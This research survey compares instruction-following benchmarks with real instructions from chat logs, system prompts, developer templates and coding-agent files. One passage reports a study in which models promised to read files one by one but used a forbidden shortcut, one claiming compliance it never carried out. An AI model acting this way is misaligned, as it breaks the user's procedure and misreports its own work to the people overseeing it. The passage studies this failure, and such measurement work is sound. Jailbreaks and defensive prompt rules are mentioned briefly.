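*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes constraints on style and situation, and uses GPT-4 to judge replies where fixed rules wouldn't work. Each request starts simple and gains one constraint at a time, up to five. One starts as a question about how the US states got their names. The next version adds that the answer should be in the style of Shakespeare, and the one after that adds some humour. Zhou and colleagues rejected constraints of this kind.

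FollowBench has 820 instructions. The largest group, with 200, tests whether a model can follow the right pattern when some of the examples in the prompt use a different one. Users probably don't often set that problem on purpose. Of the rest, 150 concern style, 150 format, 125 content, 110 the situation and 85 a mixture. Half of the situation group consists of mathematical word problems, reasoning about time and space, and coding tasks. Only 15 instructions in that group involve playing a role, the task most like an operator telling a model to be a shop's support assistant.

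Some of FollowBench's requests came from online platforms, but language models drafted many of the added constraints, which people then selected or edited. So although FollowBench includes more kinds of instruction than IFEval, it does not show that its mix of instructions resembles real use.

Its judge, GPT-4, also received every earlier version of the prompt, which showed the constraint added at each step. It agreed with the majority of three experts on 88% of 100 test cases with those earlier versions and on 79% without them. A difference of nine cases is not a precise estimate, but the lower figure is probably closer to the same judge's agreement with experts on a customer's message, which has no earlier versions.

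In InFoBench, Qin and colleagues split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, such as whether each hotel review is only one sentence long. A model's score is the share of questions with the answer yes. Of the instructions, 252 form an "Easy Set" based on earlier research. Experts wrote the other 248, the "Hard Set", and a second expert checked each one. The table gives the share of questions with each label, and a question can have several:

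| Type | Easy Set | Hard Set | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 75% | 56% | 62% |
| Format | 24% | 40% | 35% |
| Number | 1% | 26% | 19% |
| Style | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Language | 7% | 8% | 7% |

The share for content is high partly because the basic task counts as a requirement, which it wouldn't in IFEval. If someone asks for a questionnaire for hotel guests, for example, one requirement is that the reply is a questionnaire.

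The experts' new instructions contain far more numbers than the older ones. Qin and colleagues wanted harder and more varied instructions, and they preferred requirements with a clear answer. They considered the vague requirements in the Easy Set a weakness, even though a judge model could have tried to assess them. Their example is a questionnaire that has to be "helpful", a word that people interpret differently. But real users do write "make it helpful", and a test without such instructions doesn't measure how well a model works out what they mean.

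### What all four sets leave out

The made-up shop's system prompt shows what the change of checker adds. The last four rows of this table record whether each set has a type of constraint close to the shop's:

| | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 541 prompts | 300 prompts | 820 instructions | 500 instructions |
| Origin of constraints | List of 25 types | User feedback and researchers | Researchers and language models | Earlier research and experts |
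| Checker | Program | Program | Program or GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Replies under 120 words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warm tone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order look-up | No | No | No | No |
| Refund rules | No | No | No | No |

Using judge models lets test sets cover the warm tone, but none of the four sets includes the look-up or the refund rules. A program could check both with the tool log and the shop's records. The sets can't include such rules because they score only the text of a reply and give the model no order database.

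IFEval and IFBench leave out tone because a program must be able to check each instruction. All four sets test only text, so they leave out tools and records. Replacing the programs with judge models would fix only the gap in tone. The four sets also put their instructions in the user's messages, so they don't test system prompts.

### Which sets are still in use

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote that developers of most models reported IFEval scores. By then the test was becoming too easy. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reports that GPT-5 scored 95.9%, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

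IFBench took over part of its role. In 2025, Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into a single score. On May 11, 2026, Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated, meaning scores had not clustered near the top. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated the leading models well enough.

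Both descriptions are partly right. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page rose only from 82.9% to 83.3% between May and November. But in May, Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 59% on IFBench while ranking near the top of the overall index. The test still separated some strong models, though in a different order from the rest of the index.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components in the current index, and IFBench isn't one of them. The company still runs IFBench separately on new models, asking each of 294 questions from the single-turn version five times. None of the nine components is dedicated to testing instruction following, but the office automation test gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule while doing it.

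In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues wrote that several developer reports on leading models measured instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score. That score measures how often a model satisfies constraints like those in the table of seven groups, but not how well it answers the request.

FollowBench is still used, mainly in research. Yoon and colleagues used it with two newer benchmarks to test whether their training method helped beyond constraints that a program can check. They cited InFoBench only as earlier work.

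Researchers also reuse IFEval's checking program in new experiments. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user gives a model a role, such as cardiologist. They added IFEval-style constraints to tasks from real conversations. In their example, the model has to write an emergency guideline on heart failure without commas and begin it with a title in double angle brackets. Giving the model a role lowered accuracy on such constraints by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. Ji and colleagues describe this as a loss of instruction-following accuracy, which it may be, but the experiment doesn't show whether a cardiologist persona would also make a model worse at following a hospital's rules about doses.

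## What users ask for: evidence from conversation logs

A coverage audit also needs a sample of instructions that people have actually given. AI companies have huge numbers of these but rarely share them, so researchers mostly work with three public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and a demo site for Vicuna, an early open model. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that people chose to post online. WildChat has over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

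### How Lior and colleagues built WildIFEval

WildIFEval, the source of one of the lists of types compared earlier, is the largest set of constraints from these logs. Lior and colleagues made it by applying the filters described earlier to LMSYS-Chat-1M, with an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, picking out the 10% of messages most likely to have constraints. They also removed toxic messages. Three steps followed:

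1. GPT-4o split each message into a task and a list of constraints.
2. Lior and colleagues thinned out 15 constraints that each appeared in more than 40 tasks, and dropped the few tasks with more than eight constraints.
3. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, assigned each constraint to one of the eight types.

This left 7,523 tasks with 24,731 different constraints, or about 3.25 per task.

Llama's filtering probably affects what the set contains more than anything else does. The prompt lists six phrases that signal a constraint, such as "write in the format of" and "avoid mentioning". Three of the six are about what to put in or leave out, and none is about length. The prompt also includes five worked examples. One treats a request for ideas for an app inspired by *The Hunger Games* with "a fun twist" as having constraints. Another treats a request to turn $100 into more money "as quick as possible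 with good returns" as having none, though many people would disagree.

Llama must also reject any request that a model couldn't answer without asking for more information. It would probably reject the request from the customer with the cracked kettle, since the shop's assistant would first need an order number.

### Most constraints are about content

The most common constraint types in WildIFEval are include/avoid and focus/emphasis, both of which concern what a reply is about. Editing is the rarest. Lior and colleagues found that about 65% of constraints start with a verb. Of these, 21.1% start with "Provide", 19.2% with "Do" and 8.7% with "Write". Most of those starting with "Do" are presumably "Do not", which would make about one constraint in eight a prohibition. But GPT-4o wrote the lists of constraints, so their wording comes partly from the model.

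These results can be checked against a smaller set, RealInstruct, which Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*. Drawn from ShareGPT, it too uses only first messages in English and leaves out code. Its test set has 302 instructions with 1,055 constraints. People checked every one, and 42.4% of the lists of constraints that GPT-4 produced needed correcting or rewriting. WildIFEval's lists come from a newer model but had no such check.

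Ferraz and colleagues then sorted the constraints by hand:

| Category | Share of constraints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 28.8% | Divide the story into parts to keep up the suspense |
| Include something | 26.4% | Points about water safety |
| Do something for each item | 6.4% | Three dishes for each restaurant |
| Tone or writing style | 5.9% | Communicate as Taylor Swift would |
| Leave something out | 5.3% | No hashtags |
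| Include details | 4.5% | Detailed but easy explanations |
| Layout | 3.7% | JSON or bullet points |
| Number of items | 3.2% | Ten slides |
| Number of words | 2.7% | Between 100 and 150 words |
| Audience | 2.4% | Simple enough for a five-year-old |
| Role | 2.4% | A pregnancy expert with a column |
| Ten smaller categories | 8.4% | Canadian English |

Content constraints are the most common here as well. Requests to include something, leave something out, add detail or focus on something together make up about 37% of the constraints, and some of the "other" ones would probably fit too. Limits on words, items and overall length make up about 7%.

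Focus/emphasis, however, is one of the two most common types in WildIFEval but accounts for only 1.3% of RealInstruct. Ferraz and colleagues probably put constraints under "include something" that DeepSeek-V3 would have called focus/emphasis, since users of the two sites are unlikely to differ that much. An auditor who compares these sets with a benchmark should therefore merge the content types first.

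The agreement on content is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lior and colleagues took their filtering question and splitting prompt from Ferraz and colleagues. The splitting prompt turns much of a task's subject matter into constraints. In one WildIFEval example, a user asks for an essay based on an outline they supply, and GPT-4o lists six constraints that all restate points in the outline, such as mentioning the billions of years before life emerged. A labeller who treated the outline as part of the task would have counted none of these as constraints. Content would probably still be the largest group under a stricter rule, but by a smaller margin.

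### How little of this IFEval contains

Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of RealInstruct's constraints fit one of IFEval's 25 types, and that 11 of those types never occurred. If a type made up 0.3% of users' constraints, a random sample of 1,055 would miss it only about 4% of the time. So each of the 11 is probably rarer than that, at least among requests like these. (The calculation is rough, because constraints in the same message aren't independent.)

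The 6.3% figure depends on how strictly one matches requests to the constraint types. Counting requests like "Make sure to include points about water safety", which resemble IFEval's keyword constraints, would raise it a lot. But a program that searches for "water safety" would accept an essay that mentions it once and makes no points about it.

A program can check some constraints that IFEval doesn't include, such as the number of slides, so the 6.3% figure doesn't measure how many of the constraints a program could check. The categories that are mostly easy to check (layout, number of items, number of words, language, parts of speech, forbidden words and repeated phrases) add up to about 12%. Including some of the things users asked to leave out, such as hashtags, would raise the total slightly. On this evidence, a test that included every constraint a short program can check would still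 miss most of what these users asked for.

### Three requests, constraint by constraint

Lior and colleagues reproduce some of the data behind these figures. One user asks for a poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted but ends up loving his family. Another tells the model to act as a yoga coach whose student has made three mistakes in a pose. The table lists the constraints that GPT-4o extracted and the types that DeepSeek-V3 assigned. The last column is a judgment about what a program like IFEval's could check.

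| Request | Constraint | Type | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy poem | 16 lines long | Length | Yes |
| Puppy poem | Mention the puppy's black spots | Include/avoid | Partly: it can search for "black spots" but would miss "spots like coal" |
| Puppy poem | At least two lines of dialogue from the family | Include/avoid | Partly: it can find quotation marks but not tell who is speaking |
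| Yoga coach | Act as a yoga coach | Persona and role | No |
| Yoga coach | Identify the three mistakes | Editing | Partly: it can search for "spine", "arms" and "knees" |
| Yoga coach | Give professional and encouraging advice on each | Style and tone | No |
| Yoga coach | Mention no other mistakes | Include/avoid | No |
| Yoga coach | Speak directly to the student | Persona and role | No |

Only one of the eight constraints is fully checkable. For example, a 16-line poem about a cat could pass all three checks for the puppy request if the cat had a toy with black spots and the cat's owners talked.

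One of the eight labels also looks wrong. It classifies identifying mistakes in a yoga pose as editing, which in WildIFEval means changing a text that the user has supplied. Eight labels are too few to estimate the overall error rate well, but errors matter more for a rare type like editing, because a few wrong labels can make up a good part of it.

A third user's request is much easier for a program to check. The user gives the model a sentence about house prices or something similar ("the sale price is typically around 50 to 70k") and asks for the average price. The answer must be a number with no other characters, contain no words, and not include a percent sign. GPT-4o lists these as three constraints, and DeepSeek-V3 classifies two as length and one as include/avoid. But a reply made up only of digits satisfies all three, so the set counts one demand three times, under two types. The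 remaining constraints are harder to check. For example, the model has to say "low confidence" if it isn't sure, and a program can't tell whether it should have been sure.

### Which constraints occur together

IFEval combines constraints at random. Lior and colleagues tested whether users do the same by calculating pointwise mutual information (PMI) for each pair of types:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

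P(a) is how often type a occurs, and P(a and b) is how often types a and b occur together. Suppose 20% of tasks include a role and 30% include a style. If the two were unrelated, 6% of tasks would include both, and the PMI would be 0. The PMI would be positive if 9% of tasks included both and negative if only 3% did.

Few pairs scored above 0. Persona and style appear together slightly more often than by chance, probably because a user who asks for a grumpy old man also wants him to sound grumpy. Users rarely combine format with style or persona, or editing with focus. One likely reason so few scores are positive is that users often give several constraints of the same type, as in the essay outline, which leaves less room for other types.

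A test that attaches constraints at random will therefore contain pairs that users seldom ask for, such as a table written in the voice of a pirate, and too few requests with five or six related demands about content.

### How many messages carry a constraint

WildIFEval and RealInstruct contain only requests with constraints, so their averages (3.25 and 3.5 constraints per task, respectively) don't represent a typical message. Most messages may have no explicit constraints.

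Ferraz and colleagues used Mistral 7B to filter ShareGPT and found constraints in 44% of English first messages that weren't about code. They take 30%, the figure from the part of the data that people reviewed, as their estimate for real requests in general.

It isn't clear what the 30% is a share of. The reviewers' guidelines describe the messages as already marked by the model as containing constraints. If so, reviewers accepted only 30% of the 44%, or about 13% of all the messages. That would underestimate the true share, because reviewers also rejected requests that were harmful, contained personal information or made no sense without more context, and because the model must have missed some constraints. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 44%.

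Other groups give instructions differently. *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI* (2025) labelled 84% of the prompts from 49 students "Specify". That label is probably broader than "constraint", but the gap is large enough to suggest that people are more specific when they have a particular piece of work to produce. Developers spell out even more. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected prompts from software code and found that only 4% contained just a task.

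WildIFEval keeps only the top 10% of messages, so if 30% have constraints, it discards two-thirds of those. Llama was less sure about the discarded messages, and many are probably short or casual, like "explain this simply". A test built from the rest would barely measure how models handle constraints that users mention only in passing.

### Constraints that arrive later

WildIFEval and RealInstruct leave out everything after the first message. For *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) classified what users asked for in a random sample of 294 conversations from ShareGPT and WildChat. The median conversation had only two user messages, but a few were very long, and 76% of the 1,247 user messages came after the first in their conversation.

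Many later messages react to what the model has just written. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort user messages from WildChat:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Excluding first requests, 36% of the messages were further attempts with feedback. After the fifth turn, these made up 83% of what users wrote. They averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests.

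Many feedback comments set a constraint, such as "Could you provide more details?", but others may only point out an error, such as a wrong date. New requests can also add constraints. Later messages are numerous and often ask for changes, but there seems to be no published count of constraints by turn, so we don't know what share of all constraints they contain.

Unlike WildIFEval, Canaverde and colleagues collected constraints from every user message. An example they wrote for their extraction prompt shows what a set of first messages can miss. The user's first message is only "Hello!" Later messages ask for a formal 300-word email to a boss who schedules too many meetings, then for suggestions in a bulleted list, and finally for a more polite tone. A set built from first messages would record none of the conversation's four constraints.

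"More polite" also differs from the constraints in a single-message test, because it only makes sense in comparison with an earlier reply. The same is true of "shorter", which a program could easily check by comparing two word counts, but only if the test keeps the earlier reply. WildIFEval omits later messages, which may be one reason that editing is so rare in it, since people often ask for changes once they have seen a draft. It also leaves out code, which people often ask a model to edit.

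### What people say they want

Logs record only what users typed, but researchers can also ask users directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, surveyed 51 people at a large technology company in autumn 2023. All had experience writing prompts, and more than half were software engineers. They described 134 real situations, up to three each, in which constraining a model's output would be necessary or useful.

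The answers look very different from the chat logs. A standard or custom format came up in 26.1% of cases, choosing from a fixed list of options in 23.9%, and valid JSON and length in 16.4% each. Style, tone or persona came up in 6.7%, and including particular content in 2.2%. A case could fall into several categories.

A program can check most of the common requests here, so IFEval's instructions about JSON, bullet points and fixed options look much closer to real needs than they do when compared with RealInstruct. The difference probably comes from how the output is used. One respondent wanted to put the model's JSON straight into a web request, where a missing bracket would cause a failure that someone reading an answer in a chat window wouldn't face.

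The question probably also encouraged such answers. People thinking about where they need a constraint will remember when a model's mistake broke something, and may not think of "mention my manager's location" as a constraint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to casual chat users or to other companies.

The survey also asked how precisely the model should keep to each constraint. Most respondents wanted formats and options followed exactly but accepted an approximate length. Under IFEval's rules, a reply of 151 words fails a 150-word limit just as a reply of 600 words does. This is stricter than most people seem to want, though it suits the respondent whose video titles had to fit within 100 characters.

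Users don't state all their preferences as instructions. Jin and colleagues used the conversation histories of 5,000 WildChat users to infer what each preferred. About 50% seemed to want full answers and 36% concise ones, while 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. These figures are guesses based on what users happened to ask, so someone who uses ChatGPT for office reports will appear to prefer a serious tone in general. But if the figures are even roughly right, many users have preferences about length and tone that they rarely state, and counts of explicit constraints will understate how much length and tone matter to them.

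### Who wrote these messages

People visit Chatbot Arena to try out and compare models, and some of their requests reflect this. In one WildIFEval request, the user tells the model that it is Vicuna and has to beat GPT-4 in a rap battle. Lior and colleagues also found that some of the tasks with many constraints were jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into producing text it is supposed to refuse. Users may invent difficult constraints to find out what a model can do, much as benchmark builders do. Lior and colleagues warn that the site's users may not represent the general population or all uses of language models.

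ShareGPT has a different bias because people chose which conversations to post. They were probably more likely to post a striking poem than a dull email, which would raise the proportion of creative requests and perhaps of requests with elaborate constraints.

Restricting the data to English also removes many conversations. Only 56% of the 294 conversations that Shelby and colleagues sampled were in English, and the rest were in 20 other languages. Speakers of those languages may well ask for different things, such as the use of a formal word for "you", which English lacks.

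The logs are also old. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from April to August 2023, when chatbots could do far less. People now let models work on files, calendars and whole software projects, so they have reason to give instructions that hardly anyone would have typed in 2023, such as "don't send anything until I've checked it". The old logs can't show how common these instructions are now.

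Finally, some of the "users" are developers. One WildIFEval task sets out rules for answering questions about a PDF, including how to cite page numbers and what to write if the document doesn't contain the answer. It has only the placeholder "{question}" where the question should be. Evidently somebody pasted in a template meant for a product, or a program sent it without filling in the placeholder. The request about sale prices, with its seven numbered rules and its ban on percent signs, looks like another template. Prompts like these contain many constraints, so even a few can make chat users seem more demanding, and more interested in exact formats, than they are.

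## What operators ask for: evidence from system prompts and developer pipelines

Operators write instructions in several forms. A company with a chatbot writes a system prompt. Developers whose software calls a model write prompt templates, with gaps that the software fills with text such as a customer's question. Programmers who work with coding agents keep instruction files alongside their code. Most companies keep these texts private, so researchers rely on the few that are published, on leaked prompts and on open-source software.

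### Tools take up most of the words

Patsakis and colleagues sorted 407 system prompts by function, including 155 for chat assistants, 108 for coding agents and 99 for narrow or embedded assistants, the group closest to the made-up shop's assistant. They counted words and also grouped 4,725 lines with emphatic markers, such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", by subject. The table shows both counts. A dash means a count has no separate group for that subject.

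| Subject | Share of words | Share of emphatic lines |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% | 13.5% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| Editing files and code safely | – | 10.1% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Safety policy, harmful content | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy | – | 4.8% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Law and copyright | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Keeping the prompt secret | – | 1.6% |
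| Commands planted in web pages or emails | 0.2% | – |

Another 11.7% of the words fall under "other", and at least 48% of the emphatic lines match none of the subjects listed.

Among the emphatic lines, rules about tools outnumber rules about harmful content by 11.4 to 1. Operators may still care about harm, but they probably have less need to write rules about it because developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. General training doesn't cover how a particular company's order database works, so the operator has to explain that.

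The 58% figure for tool text is rough. The sorting program got 35 of 48 test blocks right (73%), including four of the six it had labelled as tool text. With only six blocks, the true rate for tool text could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. If it is two-thirds, correctly labelled tool text makes up about 39% of the words, plus any tool text the program put in other groups. Tool text is therefore probably the largest group, but its exact share is unknown.

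It also isn't a share of instructions, since a tool description can be long without adding a rule, as with the shop's order database. Nobody seems to have counted the individual constraints in these prompts.

Pooling the words also gives long prompts more weight. Judging by average lengths, chat assistants supply over half of the words, while narrow and embedded assistants make up 24% of the prompts but only about 8% of the words. The mix of content also differs a lot between products. Tool text makes up more than 80% of coding agents' prompts, while search assistants' prompts are mostly formatting and citation rules.

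### Published prompts and their longer versions

For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues compared the system prompt that Anthropic publishes with a longer version from the leaked collections. The values in the last two rows of this table are the average shares multiplied by the average lengths, so they are approximate.

| | Published | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
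| Safety share | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Tool share | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Safety words | about 1,060 | about 1,800 |
| Tool words | about 530 | about 11,600 |

An auditor who sampled only the published prompts would conclude that operators write twice as much about safety as about tools, but the longer versions contain over six times as much about tools as about safety. The longer versions also contain more words about safety than the published ones, so safety's share falls only because they have so much more text about tools.

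The type of instruction that looks most common therefore depends on the collection an auditor samples from. The longer versions are probably closer to what the models receive in Anthropic's own apps, since those apps give the models tools, but nobody outside the company has verified them. For four of the five models, the longer version contained 76% to 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences, but for Sonnet 4.6 it contained only 38%. A high overlap suggests that the shared part is genuine, but it doesn't establish whether the other 17,000 or so words are accurate or complete. All five pairs also come from one company.

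### Custom chatbots

Neumann and colleagues studied a very different set of prompts. Of their 1,309 prompts, 1,107 belong to custom chatbots with a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners or designing logos for health apps. ChatGPT users can make such chatbots without writing software, so many of these operators are probably individuals, not companies. The other 202 prompts come from general assistants, configurable tools such as coding assistants, and templates meant for wide use.

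A language model scored the whole prompts, and then 40,116 pieces of them, for the seven topics listed earlier. Most topics were about equally common in both kinds of prompt. The clearest differences were in two of them:

- The AI's role and identity took up over 40% of the pieces in custom chatbots' prompts and over 25% in the others.
- Deployment and operation, which includes the available tools, appeared in over 20% of the custom chatbots' prompts and over 40% of the others.

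Someone building a German tutor mostly has to describe the tutor, while a company with a general assistant has to explain what the assistant can search, open and run. Custom chatbots make up 85% of the collection, so they dominate any overall figure. If the rate for deployment and operation were exactly 20% among custom chatbots and 40% among general assistants, the overall rate would be 23%, which would badly understate how common the topic is for general assistants.

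Neumann et al. and Patsakis et al. agree that operators write about tools, identity and style, but their evidence isn't fully independent because three of the four collections that Patsakis et al. merged also supplied some of Neumann et al.'s prompts. Neumann et al. removed numbers from the text before clustering it into topics, which may be one reason length limits did not form their own topic.

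### Templates in developers' software

Prompt templates show what developers ask for when software often reads the reply before a person does. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) studied 2,163 templates from open-source applications that had at least five stars on GitHub and a recent update. Using a language model to analyze the templates, they found an output format or style in 39.7%, other constraints in 35.7%, a role in 28.4% and a series of steps in 27.5%. After plain text, JSON was the most common output format.

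Of the further constraints, 46.0% excluded something, 35.6% required something to be included and 10.5% limited the number of words. In RealInstruct's chat requests, only 5.3% of constraints excluded something. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers forbid things far more often than chat users do.

Developers also tell the model not to make up an answer, add text around the code, or write a database query that changes the data. A program can check the last two prohibitions, but checking the first requires knowing what the model could have known.

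An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests why developers write so many of these rules. They tested 15 filled-in templates that asked for JSON and described each field. Llama 3 returned JSON with no other text 40% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 87% of the time. Adding a sentence that forbade any other text raised both to 100%. Both models are old, and operators' instructions partly reflect the weaknesses of the models they were using, so a sample from 2024 may contain many rules that developers no longer need.

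Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, went a step further and derived checks from templates. They took 2,087 templates that developers had shared on a public website run by LangChain, which makes tools for building such software, as it stood in May 2024. They then used GPT-4o to produce 12,623 checks, or about six per template:

1. GPT-4o read a template and listed checks, each of which had to fit a list of types from Liu and colleagues' survey of developers.
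2. It read the template again and added requirements it had missed. Reviewers had found that the first step missed an average of 1.35 per template.
3. It removed checks that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or "difficult to validate".

In a sample of 200 templates, reviewers then wanted to add fewer than 0.02 checks per template and remove fewer than 0.2. They agreed closely with GPT-4o's list, but they started from that list, which is easier than writing their own. Vir and colleagues acknowledge that, ideally, the developers who wrote the templates would have helped write the checks.

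Structured output, such as JSON or a fixed layout, is the most common type, but the method's third step favours it by removing requirements that are hard to test. IFEval used a similar filter. Liu and colleagues also have no type for calling tools, so a rule about tools has to go under another heading, such as doing nothing that the instructions didn't request.

No one seems to have published a count of how many of the 12,623 checks a program could carry out. Programs can mostly check structured output, fixed options and length, but not tone, truthfulness or staying on topic. One template asks the model to summarise a financial table in no more than five highlights and in a professional tone. The reviewers' examples of good checks for it are the limit of five, the tone and a ban on repeating a highlight. A program could count the highlights if the model lists them, but a person or a judge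 model would have to check the tone and the repetition.

Some requirements can't be tested with a single reply. Another template has the model offer three versions of the next sentence of an academic paper, add the one the user picks, and repeat this until the user types "quit". A test of that instruction has to include several turns and a "quit".

### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents read instruction files that programmers keep in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. The two best known are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub repositories on October 16, 2026. Of these, 26.3% had at least one of the two files, as did 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars.

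Language models split the files into 341,852 statements. In the average repository, 52.6% of statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references such as commands and links. Nearly half of what programmers write for their agents therefore isn't instruction in the strict sense, which is another reason to be careful with word counts.

Rules about the code appear in 88.7% of the repositories, rules about the workflow in 85.4% and rules about the agent's own conduct in 79.3%. The most common specific subject is checking the work before declaring it finished (49.7%), followed by writing tests (48.2%). More than half of the repositories have a rule that applies at a particular moment in the workflow, and more than half have a rule with an exception.

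A program can easily check some of these rules. Of the files with rules on commit messages, the notes that accompany each code change, 36.7% require a standard format and 10.0% limit the length of the first line. Other rules take judgment to check, such as a ban on weakening a test so that faulty code passes it. Rules also conflict between projects. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting the AI, while 59 repositories require it, so an agent that always or never credits the AI will break the rules of some projects.

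The figures on subjects are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' labels and agreed with the models on the broad subject only 43% to 50% of the time. The models agreed with one another much more closely, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. Zarzycki and the models agreed more often on whether a statement was a rule or a description, at 82% to 83% once references were left out.

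*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories where coding agents had already proposed changes. People labelled the files using 16 categories from *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, 2025), and two labellers reached a kappa of 0.80 on 400 files. Few files covered categories such as security and performance. An earlier study of CLAUDE.md files, *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), likewise found that programmers mostly explain how to run and maintain the code and less often address broader qualities.

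Shanto and colleagues also compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different files in the same repository and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In one project, AGENTS.md specifies the program Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md specifies Biome. Such conflicts can arise only where the files have separate content, which was true of only 598 of the 2,388 repositories in Zarzycki's census that had both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. In most of the rest, one file pointed to the other.

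System prompts contain similar tensions. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of their 407 prompts ask for both brevity and thoroughness, and that 116 both ban lists and require lists, tables or similar formatting. Many of these instructions are compatible, because an operator may want short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones. But the model has to work out which rule applies, and test sets like IFEval, whose builders removed clashing constraints, don't measure how well it does this.

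### Instructions about how to do the work

A process instruction, such as "Check your work before you say it's finished", sets the method, and a model can break it and still deliver a good result. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time, without scripts or help from other agents. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty with a single command. As with the shop's order look-up, only the log of tool calls shows what the assistant did.

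Shin tested six models on instructions of this kind. In 60 sessions with the default set-up, none of the models read the files as instructed. All ten times, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it would read them, but it never did. When Shin removed the tools that allowed the shortcut, compliance rose to about 75%. Compliance also varied by task, from 4% for masking personal data to 97% for keeping an audit trail. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

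The measurement problem is the same for any model. Nine people who read only the replies recognised none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin argues that neither people nor judge models can reliably tell from the text alone whether a model has complied.

A reply can still contain clues about whether the model followed the method. If a summary misses an obvious error in the thirty-seventh file, the model probably didn't read that file properly. Shin planted errors to check for this. Planted errors can expose careless work, but finding one doesn't prove that the model followed the method, because it may have used a script.

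How much this matters depends on why the operator wants the method followed. A programmer who tells an agent to run the tests mostly wants working code, and can rerun the tests to check. An auditor may have a legal duty to examine each file, so a correct summary produced by a forbidden shortcut would still be a failure. The shop falls between these two cases. If the model doesn't look up the order before telling a customer that the kettle has shipped, it may be right by luck, and nobody reading the reply will notice that it skipped the lookup.

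Shin counts about 75 benchmarks from 2022 to 2026 and concludes that none measures whether a model follows a user's procedure. AGENTIF comes close to measuring this with its tool constraints, such as staying off the internet.

Even a tool log can't show whether a model followed certain process instructions. Over a quarter of Mao and colleagues' templates set out steps, and one such step is to review the context and analyse current trends before suggesting blog topics. A model can do or skip this without calling a tool, so the only possible evidence is the reasoning it writes down, which may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

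### Words, prompts or rules

The shop's system prompt showed that counting words and counting rules can give very different results. Counting how many operators mention a subject at all gives a third result.

Zarzycki's census shows how far a count of projects and a count of rules can diverge in the same files. In this table, a directive is any statement that binds the agent, from a strict rule to a permission:

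| Kind of directive | Repositories with at least one | Average share of a repository's directives |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | 82.9% | 26.0% |
| Prohibits something | 77.8% | 15.8% |
| Vague | 40.5% | 3.5% |

A model that ignored every prohibition could still follow about 84% of a typical project's directives, yet more than three-quarters of the projects would have at least one rule it was liable to break. An operator choosing a model would care about that risk, but a test weighted by the share of rules would mostly reflect the 84% figure.

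The share of prompts that contain a given feature also rises with prompt length. If each directive has a 3.5% chance of being vague, independently of the others, a project with 15 directives has a 41% chance of containing at least one vague directive, and a project with 50 has an 83% chance. Length affects the comparison between custom chatbots and general assistants, because the custom chatbots' prompts average 2,841 characters, while most groups of the other prompts average several times that. Longer prompts have more room to mention tools, so length may explain part of the difference in deployment and operation.

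### What the collections leave out

The biggest gap in these collections is private business use. A bank's rules for its support assistant, or a hospital's for summarising patients' notes, will rarely be published online. Customer support accounts for 18 of the 2,087 templates in PROMPTEVALS, fewer than the 29 for analysing horse races. We can't tell from these collections whether rules like the shop's 30-day refund limit are among the most common instructions in business or fairly rare.

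The collections also lean towards a few famous products. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the 407 files in Patsakis and colleagues' collection, which spans 62 vendors. No other collection has a counterpart for 341 of the files, so comparing collections can't confirm that those files are genuine.

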